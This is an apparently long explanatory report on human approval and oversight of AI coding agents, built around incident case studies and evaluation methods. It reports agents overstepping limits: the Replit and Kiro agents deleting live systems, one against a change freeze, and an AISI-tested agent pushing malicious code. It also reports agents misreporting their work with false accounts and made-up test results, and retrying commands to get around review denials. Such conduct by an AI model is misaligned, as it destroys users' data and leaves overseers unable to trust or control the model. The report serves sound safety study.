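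Neither company presents its reviewer as a guarantee. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully approved every action. The company still advises manual review for high-stakes infrastructure. OpenAI's testers found that Auto-review wrongly approved some commands. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect this kind of system ever to provide firm guarantees.

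A model that hides its intent is a harder problem. Auto mode could still stop it if one of its actions broke a rule, since the reviewer ignores the agent's explanations. If every action looks harmless, both companies point to a different safeguard, monitoring the model's reasoning.

OpenAI combines Auto-review with other safeguards for its own staff. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (2026) describes a sandbox that employees can't switch off and a list of approved network destinations. Codex also logs its actions. When security software reports something unusual, another AI model compares the logs with the original request and sends its analysis to the security team. People on that team review a small number of suspicious events with the evidence already assembled, usually after the action has happened.

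## Incident reports and who is blamed

When an AI product does serious damage, the public usually learns about it from someone involved, such as the user, the company, a court, or employees talking to a journalist. Most of these accounts also say who was at fault. Anyone who compares copilots with autonomous agents by counting incidents therefore depends on how other people assigned blame. For each case below, it helps to ask what the person could see, what they could have stopped, and what they were blamed for.

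### Two deleted databases

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. In July 2025, he was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. According to SaaStr, after nine days of work the agent deleted the app's live database, including 1,206 records about executives. Lemkin had repeatedly told it to stop changing anything, and eleven of those warnings were in capital letters.

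Lemkin could read the agent's messages but didn't know that the test version of the app used the same database as the live one. Replit also had no mode for discussing plans with the agent without letting it change anything, so Lemkin could enforce the freeze only through written instructions. After the deletion, the agent wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered. SaaStr says this error nearly prevented the recovery, which eventually succeeded.

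Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". The company announced separate databases for testing and live use, along with a planning-only mode. SaaStr wrote that the agent had "panicked" and "lied", but also that it had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. The shared database and the missing planning mode were Replit's design choices. A record that lists only "AI failure" would omit the causes that Replit began fixing within days.

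Public databases can also misreport the damage. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs an incident monitor with AI-written summaries. Its entry *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) describes the data loss as permanent.

Another user blamed himself for a similar loss. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev used Claude Code to update a website. A setup mistake on a new laptop made the live system look like duplicates that were safe to delete, and the agent erased it, including years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon support. He wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and removed safety checks by letting it carry out the changes from start to finish.

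The difference in blame is partly fair, because Lemkin had forbidden changes and Grigorev had delegated them. But anyone counting incidents by the users' own explanations would attribute one deletion to the AI and the other to the user, even though an agent carried out both and neither man seems to have approved the deletion itself.

### "User error" at Amazon

In December 2025, an outage hit AWS Cost Explorer, a tool Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending. The Financial Times reported that the outage lasted 13 hours. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment".

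Amazon responded that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, not AI. It stressed that the outage affected one service in one region and that no customer had asked about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorisation by default, but that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected.

Both accounts could be true, because the permissions allowed Kiro to delete the environment and Kiro chose to delete it. Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. But someone would have had to decide to delete the environment, and an engineer working by hand might not have made that decision.

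Neither the Financial Times nor Amazon says what the engineer saw before the deletion. If Kiro asked for approval and the engineer gave it, a human check failed, but if the broad permissions let Kiro proceed without asking, it was working as an autonomous agent. The second possibility seems more likely, because a senior employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the AI resolve an issue "without intervention". The newspaper also reported that the engineers hadn't required a second person's approval, which they normally would have. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, which suggests that it also thought a check was missing.

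Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to blame the user. Some employees who spoke to the Financial Times were sceptical of the company's push to use AI tools, which may have biased their accounts too. The two sides also disagree about the number of incidents. The newspaper reported a second outage at the cloud business, a claim Amazon called "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes one that attributes both events to AI tools with too much autonomy.

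A separate dispute in March 2026 involved a tool closer to a copilot. After several outages on its shopping site and app, Amazon said that only one had involved AI tools. An engineer had followed inaccurate advice that a tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still described the cause as "unrelated to AI" and called it a user error that its systems had allowed to spread too far. If an agent had drawn the same conclusion from the wiki and acted on it without an engineer, most people would have called it an AI failure.

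Internal labels can change as well. Nolan cites a CNBC report that an Amazon document listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that the reference disappeared before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. Amazon says none of the incidents involved code written by AI.

### Lawyers who signed invented citations

Court filings with invented citations are a simpler test of human review, because a lawyer can look up a citation before signing. The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Judge Castel (2023) found that Steven Schwartz had used ChatGPT to research a filing, and that ChatGPT had fabricated several of the court decisions the filing cited. Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing under penalty of perjury, because Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that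 court.

LoDuca checked the text for style and grammar but didn't read any of the cited decisions. He trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years. Schwartz admitted that he had cited one decision even though he had searched for its full text and couldn't find it. Both lawyers had the citations and the means to check them, and either could have held back the filing. The second signature added almost no protection because LoDuca relied on Schwartz's research and did none of his own.

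Castel wrote that court rules give lawyers a "gatekeeping role". He imposed a $5,000 penalty and held the lawyers' firm jointly responsible. But he found bad faith largely because of what the lawyers did afterwards, including making false statements to the court. He said the record would have looked "quite different" if they had admitted what they had done once the other side questioned the cases. So the size of a penalty is a poor guide to how carefully someone reviewed the AI's work.

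Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, maintains a database of court decisions that deal with such material. It contained an estimated 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,184 by 10 October 2026, according to the legal data company Vaquill (2026).

Only some of the 2,184 cases involve lawyers punished for careless review. Of the 1,492 US cases, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Vaquill counted professional sanctions in 116 of those 587. The database also can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. Charlotin explains that it generally includes only cases where a court found or implied that someone relied on invented material, so it doesn't count false citations that lawyers catch and remove before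 filing.

Courts sometimes hear evidence about the conditions of a review. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, a local lawyer, said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. Either his lack of time or his willingness to accept blame could explain the leniency.

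### A maintainer who refused

In another case, a human check worked. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing how well AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took on the live internet, in 10 of 122 test runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

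The maintainer had advantages that users of coding agents often lack. Deciding which code to accept is a central part of a maintainer's job, and a proposed change stays out of the project until someone accepts it. The maintainer also didn't need to accept the change to finish a task of their own. In the approval experiments, by contrast, the people who caught the fewest dangerous commands were busy coding.

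AISI's own staff had less chance to intervene. They had deliberately given the agents internet access, and their security monitoring alerted them only after the agents had acted. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI largely blamed its own choices, saying it hadn't reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models became more capable. It also warned that in several cases the safety margin was narrow and depended on "human vigilance" rather than a technical barrier.

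One refusal can't show how often maintainers catch such code. AISI could reconstruct this one because it kept records of the runs, but most refusals go unreported, so incident collections make the human check look worse than it is. But when an AI's mistake is labelled user error because a person approved it, the AI looks better, which helps the product's reputation.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes a common pattern in which the nearest human is blamed for the failure of a system they barely controlled. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the human similarly protects the reputation of the technology and its maker. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, after which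 public accounts emphasised mistakes by the operators and pilots.

Someone who is blamed after having real control isn't in a moral crumple zone, so *Mata v. Avianca* is a poor example. The Kiro outage might be a good one, depending on whether the engineer knew how broad the permissions were and had a chance to stop the deletion.

The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 is a harder case. An Uber test car was driving itself, with a safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat, when it struck Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. It had also cut the crew of each test car from two people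 to one.

The investigators nevertheless concluded that the probable cause was the failure of the operator, Vasquez, to watch the road while looking at a mobile phone. They listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors, and criticised the company for doing too little about automation complacency. They also cited Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk and Arizona's inadequate oversight of testing.

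Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for charging Uber with a crime. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez had an unobstructed view of the road ahead and could brake, so she had some control. But Uber had given one person a long monitoring task of the kind Bainbridge thought people were poorly suited to, then removed other protections. The investigation recognised both failures, but only Vasquez faced criminal charges. Someone who counted causes from the criminal case alone would therefore find only a distracted operator and miss the other causes the investigation identified.

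### How observers divide the blame

Experiments suggest that ordinary people judge similarly. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people to allocate blame in hypothetical crashes that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver able to override the first, and either could be a human or a machine.

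When only one driver made a mistake, for instance when the second driver overrode a safe course, participants put more blame on that driver, whether human or machine. In other crashes, the main driver made a mistake and the second driver failed to correct it. When a human and a machine shared control in these crashes, participants blamed the machine less than the human.

An approval prompt that fails has the same structure as the second kind of crash, because the agent proposes something harmful and the person doesn't stop it. If the result carries over, adding an approval step would reduce the blame on the AI even if the step catches nothing, so a company could benefit from a useless check. Awad and colleagues worried that the public would underreact to faults in automated cars, and suggested that juries might regulate these cars poorly if safety standards were left to them.

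This finding may not carry over fully. The participants judged short written stories about cars, and most people have strong expectations about what a driver should do. They may be more forgiving of someone who approved an unreadable command after 60 harmless ones, if they learn about those 60. They may also blame the company that designed the approval prompt, an option left out when the choice is between driver and car.

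### Why approvers should answer for some of it

There are good reasons to hold approvers responsible as well, even though the idea of a moral crumple zone can make any blame of the human seem unfair. An approver often knows things the AI's maker can't, such as what the user wanted or whether a client's case depends on a citation. Approvers who bear no consequences also have less reason to check. Anthropic's testers lost nothing by approving destructive commands, and they approved most of them. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer automation bias errors when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

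Responsibility also matters for the choices users make before any prompt appears, such as which systems an agent can reach, whether to keep backups and whether to turn off the checks. If the AI's maker bore every loss, users would have little reason to make these choices carefully, and some of the damage would fall on customers or colleagues who had no say. Grigorev drew this conclusion about his own deletion incident and urged others to build safeguards into their work.

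But holding people accountable doesn't give them information they lack, and it can backfire. A programmer who could be fired for approving a bad deletion may refuse more requests, or switch the agent to automatic approval so that nobody can say they approved the deletion. Harsh blame also discourages people from reporting mistakes, which makes the incident record less complete.

It is reasonable to blame an approver if a careful person with the same screen, time and workload would probably have stopped the action. LoDuca is to blame by this test, because looking up one citation would have raised serious doubts. A user who approved a routine-looking setup script with malicious code inside would not be. In both cases the company should answer for the design of the check, and its share of the blame should grow as the approver's real chance of catching the error shrinks. How much of this the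 law should enforce is a separate question.

### Recoding the same incidents

Labeling incidents by who is blamed can make the less safe product look safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company gives one team a copilot and another an autonomous agent with an automated reviewer. Both teams use the same model for the same kinds of task, and in a year the model proposes 87 wrong deletions for each team. The company labels an incident "user error" if a person requested or approved the deletion and "AI failure" otherwise.

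| | Copilot | Autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong deletions the model proposed | 87 | 87 |
| Stopped by the user or the automated reviewer | 60 | 65 |
| Wrong deletions that got through | 27 | 22 |
| Harmful deletions caused by the user's own mistake | 3 | 2 |
| Total harmful deletions | 30 | 24 |
| Labelled "AI failure" | 0 | 22 |
| Labelled "user error" | 30 | 2 |

A report that counts AI failures would show none for the copilot and 22 for the agent, even though the copilot's team suffered 30 harmful deletions and the agent's team only 24. The model was equally error-prone in both products. The report would leave out the copilot's deletions only because a person had approved them.

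If the company treats turning on automatic approval as consent to everything the agent does afterward, it can also label all 24 of the agent's deletions "user error". Neither product would then have any AI failures on record, and those records would give the company no reason to improve the model.

The company should recode the incidents by first counting harm without regard to blame. It should then ask separately whether the model produced the wrong action, whether the product failed to prevent or display it, and whether a person approved it. More than one of these can be true of the same incident. The 27 deletions by the copilot that reviewers missed would all count as both model errors and review failures. If the screen had identified the affected files in only 9 of the 27, the other 18 would also count as product failures, and telling users to pay more attention would do little to prevent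 those 18.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* shows that it is practical to record more than one cause per incident report. Its counts for the model, the software around it and user review add up to 491 across 290 reports, so a database that allowed only one cause per report would have lost at least 201 of these attributions. The study excluded reports in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. That is sensible for studying misuse by agents, but a comparison of products should include such cases, since a good check might have revealed that the request was a mistake.

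The same method would change how a database records Amazon's March outage. According to Amazon, an AI tool gave inaccurate advice, an engineer followed it, and the company's systems let the error have too broad an impact. All three contributed to the outage, and a database entry can record the engineer's action without leaving out the tool's advice.

### What an incident report should record

Four facts about the review would settle many of these disputes.

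| What to record | Details | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| What the product showed | The exact prompt or output, and whether it identified what the action would affect | Whether the person had enough information |
| Time available | Any deadline, and how long the person took to answer | Whether they could have checked |
| Earlier prompts | How many they had answered in the session, how many they had approved, and which permissions were already in force | Whether fatigue or an old permission played a part |
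| Power to refuse | What would have happened after a refusal, and whether the agent could have continued anyway | Whether the check could have prevented the harm |

For the Kiro outage, the last two rows would show whether the engineer approved the deletion or whether a broad permission let it run without a prompt. For the Replit deletion, the last row would show that Lemkin had ordered a freeze but had no setting to enforce it.

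A product can save most of this automatically when it shows a prompt. Pressure from a manager or a client is harder to capture, so investigators would need to interview the person. They should also record what the user asked for and any limits the user set, because a user can carelessly approve a command without wanting what it does.

An agent's own description of an incident isn't reliable enough for the report, and logs of its commands and their effects are better evidence. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the cases where its reaction was known. In another 11%, it gave a false account, such as made-up test results or recovery steps.

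Who writes the report also matters. A company that expects a lawsuit has reason to record little about a confusing prompt, and a user who expects to lose their job has reason to play down how quickly they approved it. AISI plans to have METR, an independent evaluation organisation, review its July incident. Few companies would arrange an outside review for every deleted database, but they could give outside investigators the original logs after serious incidents.

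Companies should keep the same record when a person refuses a dangerous action. In the invented example, users stopped 60 deletions. If the record left those out, an investigator would see only 30 harmful deletions, all approved by users, and might conclude that human review was worthless. A full record would let the investigator calculate that users caught 69% of the model's wrong deletions, compared with 75% for the automated reviewer.

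## How to evaluate a product that includes a person

Incident reports cover only harm that has already happened, so a company has to test a product to estimate its risk before release. The company can test the model alone, a person working with the model, or the whole product with its prompts, permissions and automated checks.

The agent that a user asked to clean up old branches can be tested in three ways. A test of the model alone measures how often it proposes deleting branches on the shared server. A test of the model and user together measures how many of those proposals real users stop. A test of the whole product counts the shared branches that are deleted after permission rules have let some commands skip the prompt, the automated reviewer has blocked others, and the user has approved or rejected the rest. In the formula for residual risk, the first test estimates p, the share of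 actions that are dangerous, and the second estimates c, the catch rate, but only the product test measures the harm that remains.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* recommends judging oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, counting any risks the person adds. For example, a user who stops an agent halfway through moving a database could leave the database in a worse state than if the agent had finished.

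### What OpenAI reports about its agents

Developers publish a system card with a major model to describe its tests and safeguards. Many of the tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) leave out the product's other protections to show how the model behaves by itself. One set also shows what a product feature adds. OpenAI gave its models tasks with ambiguous instructions and complex permissions in realistic workplace software, such as email and sales tools. The models did the tasks with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when to stop and get the user's approval.

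| Share of tests with a misaligned outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, without → with policy | GPT-6 Astra, without → with policy |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 18.8% → 8.0% | 3.4% → 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% → 7.4% | 6.8% → 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% → 8.8% | 4.3% → 4.5% |
| Unauthorised messages | 12.9% → 8.4% | 1.7% → 1.4% |

The policy prevented more than half of the older model's misaligned outcomes but made little difference with the newer one, which caused few to begin with. A company therefore can't assume that a safeguard tested with one model will help as much with the next.

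These figures count outcomes, so they don't show how often the agent asked when it should have, or how a real user would have answered. An approval gate depends on both. If an agent asks before 90% of its dangerous actions, and users refuse 13.6% of those requests, as Anthropic's testers did, the gate stops about 12% of dangerous actions. Training the agent to ask before every dangerous action would raise this only to 13.6%.

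OpenAI aimed to have o3 Operator, an earlier web-browsing agent, ask before actions such as submitting a purchase or sending an email. An evaluator can score an agent on this by marking the points in a set of tasks where it should ask and counting how often it does. The evaluator should also count unnecessary questions, because they contribute to approval fatigue.

A refusal helps only if the agent accepts it. OpenAI tested this by starting tasks just after Auto-review had denied a request. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the denial in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra never did. When the obstacle was a warning or an access error, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. OpenAI says that these were mostly low-stakes situations and that its other safeguards would probably stop many of the attempts.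 An agent might also work around a person's refusal, so a test of human approval should continue after the user says no.

### Good models and poor pairs

A high score for the model doesn't mean people will do well with it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of everyday medical problems. Participants had to name conditions that might be relevant and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots, and the others used whatever they normally would, mostly web searches.

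Given the full descriptions, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the people without a chatbot. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the people without a chatbot.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of their conversations with participants, partly because participants left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message was incomplete. Participants also often failed to use a correct suggestion. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% were correct, so participants had to choose between them. The participants' final lists were only slightly more accurate,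 with 39% of conditions correct.

Bean and colleagues checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted this. The models mostly passed medical exam questions on the same conditions, but their exam scores were largely unrelated to how well people did using the models. Patients simulated by a language model named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but their scores on each scenario had no relationship to real people's scores. A company that uses a model to play the approving user could be misled in the same way.

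The chatbots in this study are from 2024, so the 34.5% figure may be out of date. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether users would benefit.

Other people gain a lot from a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial of 68 medical students, those with a language model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. Medical training may have helped the students judge the model's suggestions, although the two trials also used different tasks. In the trials with doctors, AI usually helped, but doctors using it still did worse than the AI alone. A company can't tell from the model's score which of these results to expect, so it has to test the product with the people who will use it.

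### How to measure a catch rate

To measure a catch rate, an evaluator can plant dangerous actions among an agent's ordinary ones. OpenAI's method for testing Auto-review would also suit tests of people. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra edit real runs from employees' agents so that one action was no longer allowed, for instance by deleting the user's permission from a message. The edited runs look like ordinary work because nearly everything in them is real. When testing people, the evaluator can change just the text on the screen, as Anthropic did.

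The evaluator should grade the severity of each planted error before the test, since a high catch rate can hide a few disastrous misses. The errors should also differ in how they arise. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to trace what went wrong in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The error typically entered about 18% of the way through a run, long before its effects were visible. A test that plants only obviously wrong commands would miss these errors, so some planted errors should be false assumptions that the agent makes early and acts on later.

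In 72% of these runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in most cases no agent acted on it. An evaluator could test whether people catch more errors when the product displays that evidence. Noticing an error may not be enough, though, because in 31% of the runs something flagged a problem but no response removed the error. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that tests of oversight measure detection, the quality of the intervention, the time and mental effort it takes, and whether the system recovers.

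Planted errors should be about as rare as real ones, because people catch a larger share of errors when errors are common. When OpenAI tested its always-on agents, called dots, it sent them batches of 500 emails, of which 166 were attacks. This is an efficient way to test an agent, but a person who received so many attacks would soon suspect every email.

Users should not know when a planted error will appear. They can agree in advance that some prompts over the next few months may be altered, and the evaluator can explain each alteration afterwards. Even this warning may make them more careful, so the measured catch rate is more likely to be too high than too low. Models can also detect tests. In a simulation of OpenAI's internal coding work, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed signs of suspecting a test in 8.8% of tasks, compared with 0.75% in the original work.

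The participants should be real users doing their own work. Before their Python experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, who described checking less when the stakes were low, when they were in a hurry, or once the AI had done well for a while. People hired for an invented project have less at stake but have also had less time to see the agent do well, so their catch rate could be higher or lower than real users'.

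Test sessions should be as long as sessions in normal use, because both the person and the agent can get worse over time. Anthropic's testers caught fewer planted commands after 50 prompts. In OpenAI's tests of dots, the agent did a series of related tasks in which the limits of its authority often changed. It moderately overstepped its authority in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. A short test could therefore underestimate the number of dangerous actions and overestimate the share that people catch.

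The evaluator also has to count false denials, which is harder because nobody planted the safe requests. The evaluator can take a random sample of the requests that users refused and ask them why. A refusal may be correct even if the command was harmless, because the user may not have wanted it. A second reviewer with full information can then judge the remaining refusals.

### How many planted errors a test needs

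To estimate a catch rate c to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, a test needs about

n = 1.96² × c × (1 − c) / m²

independent trials. For a catch rate of 13.6% and a margin of 2 percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.1175 / 0.0004, or about 1,130.

| Catch rate | Trials for ±2 points | Trials for ±5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 1,130 | 180 |
| 50% | 2,400 | 380 |
| 80% | 1,540 | 250 |

Trials are independent only if knowing one result doesn't help predict another. Planting several errors for the same person makes the trials dependent, because a careful user tends to catch most of them and a careless one few. The evaluator must then multiply the number of trials by 1 + (k − 1)r, where k is the number of errors per person and r is how strongly one person's results resemble each other, from 0 to 1. With five errors per person and an r of 0.3, the test needs about 2,500 planted errors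 and 500 people. A test with one error per person would need fewer than half as many errors but more than twice as many people.

The test must be much larger when planted errors are rare. If one request in 100 is a planted error, users must answer 113,000 requests to see 1,130 planted errors. The catch rate for severe errors is even harder to measure precisely. If a tenth of the planted errors are severe, the test includes only 113 severe errors, and the margin of error for a 13.6% catch rate grows to about 6 percentage points.

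Comparing two versions of a product takes fewer trials if the expected change is large. An evaluator needs about 530 trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 13.6% to 20%.

### Are planted errors too artificial or too expensive?

A user who discovers that an error was planted may start looking for tricks instead of real problems or, as Bainbridge feared, stop trusting the system. Frequent planted errors can also make people better at detecting errors, as they did in the visual search experiments, so the test would measure reviewers who are more alert than usual. Evaluators can plant only the errors they think of, and attackers may find others.

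These are good reasons to plant errors rarely, base them on real incidents and tell users afterwards, but weaker reasons to skip the test, because the alternatives are worse. Approval rates don't show which requests were dangerous, incident reports leave out most errors that people catch, and simulated users failed to predict real ones in Bean and colleagues' study. An evaluator can check how realistic the planted errors are by asking other users to pick them out from a mix of real and planted requests. If those users can't, the errors are at least not obviously artificial.

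Users answer nearly all of the 113,000 requests as part of their normal work, so the test adds only the 1,130 planted ones. At half a minute each, those would take users less than ten hours in total. Preparing the errors, getting consent and checking refusals will take more work than that, but a company with a million users has the resources to do it. A small company could plant 180 errors, which is enough to tell a catch rate of 14% from one of 50%.

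Planting errors is least suitable where even a false alarm could do harm, such as in a hospital's live records. An evaluator may have to plant them in a copy of the system instead and accept that people will behave somewhat differently when using it.

### The cost of reaching a target

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure how much review a company has to pay for, which a catch rate doesn't show. They set a target for how often the agent and its reviewers together must be right, then look for the cheapest review policy that meets it.

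The researchers, most of whom work at the AI company Scale AI, tested 16 agents on 750 audits of patient records. One question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent gave a verdict and stated how confident it was. If its confidence was below a threshold, the case would go to a clinician. The accuracy of the whole arrangement is

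share accepted × accuracy on accepted cases + share reviewed × reviewer's success rate

The researchers chose each agent's threshold using half the cases and tested it on the other half. An agent passed only if the test results showed with 95% confidence that the arrangement would be right at least 76% of the time.

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.5% | 72.8% |
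| Cases sent for review | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| Estimated accuracy with review | 85.6% | 82.8% |
| Lowest reviewer success rate that still passes | 67.7% | 80.5% |

The two agents were almost equally accurate alone, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review to meet the same target. Claude Sonnet 5's confidence better predicted when it was wrong. That agent was right in about 84% of the cases it kept, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4. If each review costs $20 (an invented figure), review would cost $5,920 per 1,000 cases with Claude Sonnet 5 and $7,840 with GPT-5.4.

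The size of this gap is less reliable than the explanation for it. Chatrath and colleagues chose the pair to illustrate the point, and both agents exceeded the target because their stated confidence takes only certain values, which limits the available thresholds. For the same reason, in another pair with equal accuracy, the agent whose confidence was the better guide needed far more review (61.9% against 33.9%). The researchers therefore recommend comparing agents over a range of targets.

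More importantly, no clinician reviewed any of these cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time. If reviewers were right only 60% of the time, the GPT-5.4 arrangement would be right about 71% of the time, slightly less than the agent alone. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) also reports that less accurate reviewers made results worse than no review, in a simulation of an environmental AI system. Accuracy was 92.7% without review, 93.6% with a reviewer who was right 95% of the time, and 91.3% with one who was right 90% of the time. Many evaluations of this kind assume a perfect reviewer.

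Chatrath and colleagues address this by reporting the lowest reviewer success rate at which each agent still passes. A hospital could test whether its own clinicians reach 67.7% or 80.5%. It would have to use the cases the agent refers, which are probably harder than average.

The method takes little work for audits because the clinician sees a case only after the agent has finished. Researchers can save each run once and try many thresholds on it. With an approval-gated agent, a refusal changes what the agent does next, so the evaluator has to run or simulate the product again for each review policy. If only the target or the price of a review changes, the company can recalculate from saved runs, but it has to run the product again after a material change to the agent, its tools or the kind of case.

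### Crediting the person in a safety case

A safety case is a developer's structured argument that a product is safe enough to use. When writing one, the developer has to decide how much protection to attribute to the person.

*VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for AI agents in drug development, treats human review like any other control. The company first rates the agent's risk without counting any controls, based on what the agent could reach if those controls failed. An agent that can delete a database therefore gets the same initial rating whether or not it is supposed to ask a person first. The company then specifies what the reviewer does and tests whether the review works as part of the whole process. Burugupalli and colleagues drew on 113 sources and 18 expert interviews and applied the framework to four kinds of work, such as choosing clinical trial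 sites. They say it still needs testing to see whether different assessors would reach the same conclusions.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence and authority to judge independently, and whether their organisation protects them when they do. It uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that only look like control. The timing of the request also matters, because if an agent asks after it has done something irreversible, the person has been told about the action but can't control it.

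There is a reasonable argument for giving a product credit for human review. Some reviewers stop serious harm, as the open-source maintainer did when an agent submitted malicious code. A safety case that ignored them would overstate the risk and might lead a company to choose a worse product. Users also know what they authorised, and no automated check can fully replace that knowledge. If developers got no credit for human review, they would have less reason to spend money on clearer prompts.

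The case against counting human review as a safeguard is that developers control little of what the person does. Users can turn the prompts off, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with them off. People may also pay less attention as the agent improves, so a catch rate measured with last year's model could overstate the rate for this year's. Developers who overestimate human review could justify releasing a model without the stronger safeguards it needs.

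It is best to credit the person only with what a test has shown, for the kind of error and the conditions tested. If the person comes after another check, the relevant figure is their catch rate on the errors that check missed. Suppose a safety case allows at most 100 dangerous actions to get through out of every 1,000 attempted. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated reviewer missed 11% of the planted commands, which would leave 110. People caught only 5.2% of the commands the reviewer had missed, which would leave 104, still over the limit. If the developer instead used people's overall catch rate of 13.6%, the number would fall to 95 and the product would wrongly seem to meet the limit.

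Even the 5.2% is based on only six catches, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. At 11%, the product would barely meet the limit. The developer would need a larger test to show that the product meets it, and until then should add another safeguard or reduce the agent's access.

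## How laws and company policies count human review

A safety case can count on a reviewer to catch the kinds of errors they caught in a test. Laws seldom require such a test, even though adding a reviewer can change which duties a product must meet or exempt it altogether.

An employer might use AI to rank job applicants and have a recruiter confirm 200 rejections in an hour, or one every 18 seconds. Formally, a person made every decision, but laws differ on how much that counts.

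| Law | Legal effect of human review | What the review must be like |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk systems must allow for it | Effective, though the article sets no measure of this |
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | Takes a decision outside the limits on fully automated decisions | The AI's output must not settle the outcome in practice |
| California privacy regulations | Takes a tool outside the rules on automated decisions | The reviewer must analyse the output and have authority to change the decision |
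| US rules on clinical software | Helps to take software outside medical-device regulation | Doctors must be able to check the basis of a recommendation |

### Effective oversight under the EU AI Act

Most of the EU AI Act's duties concern high-risk systems, such as AI for hiring, credit scoring or policing. Providers, the companies that make these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. *Article 14* (European Commission, July 2026 text) requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely.

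The strictest rule covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. *Mata v. Avianca* shows why separate checks matter. The second lawyer's signature added almost nothing because he relied on the first lawyer's research.

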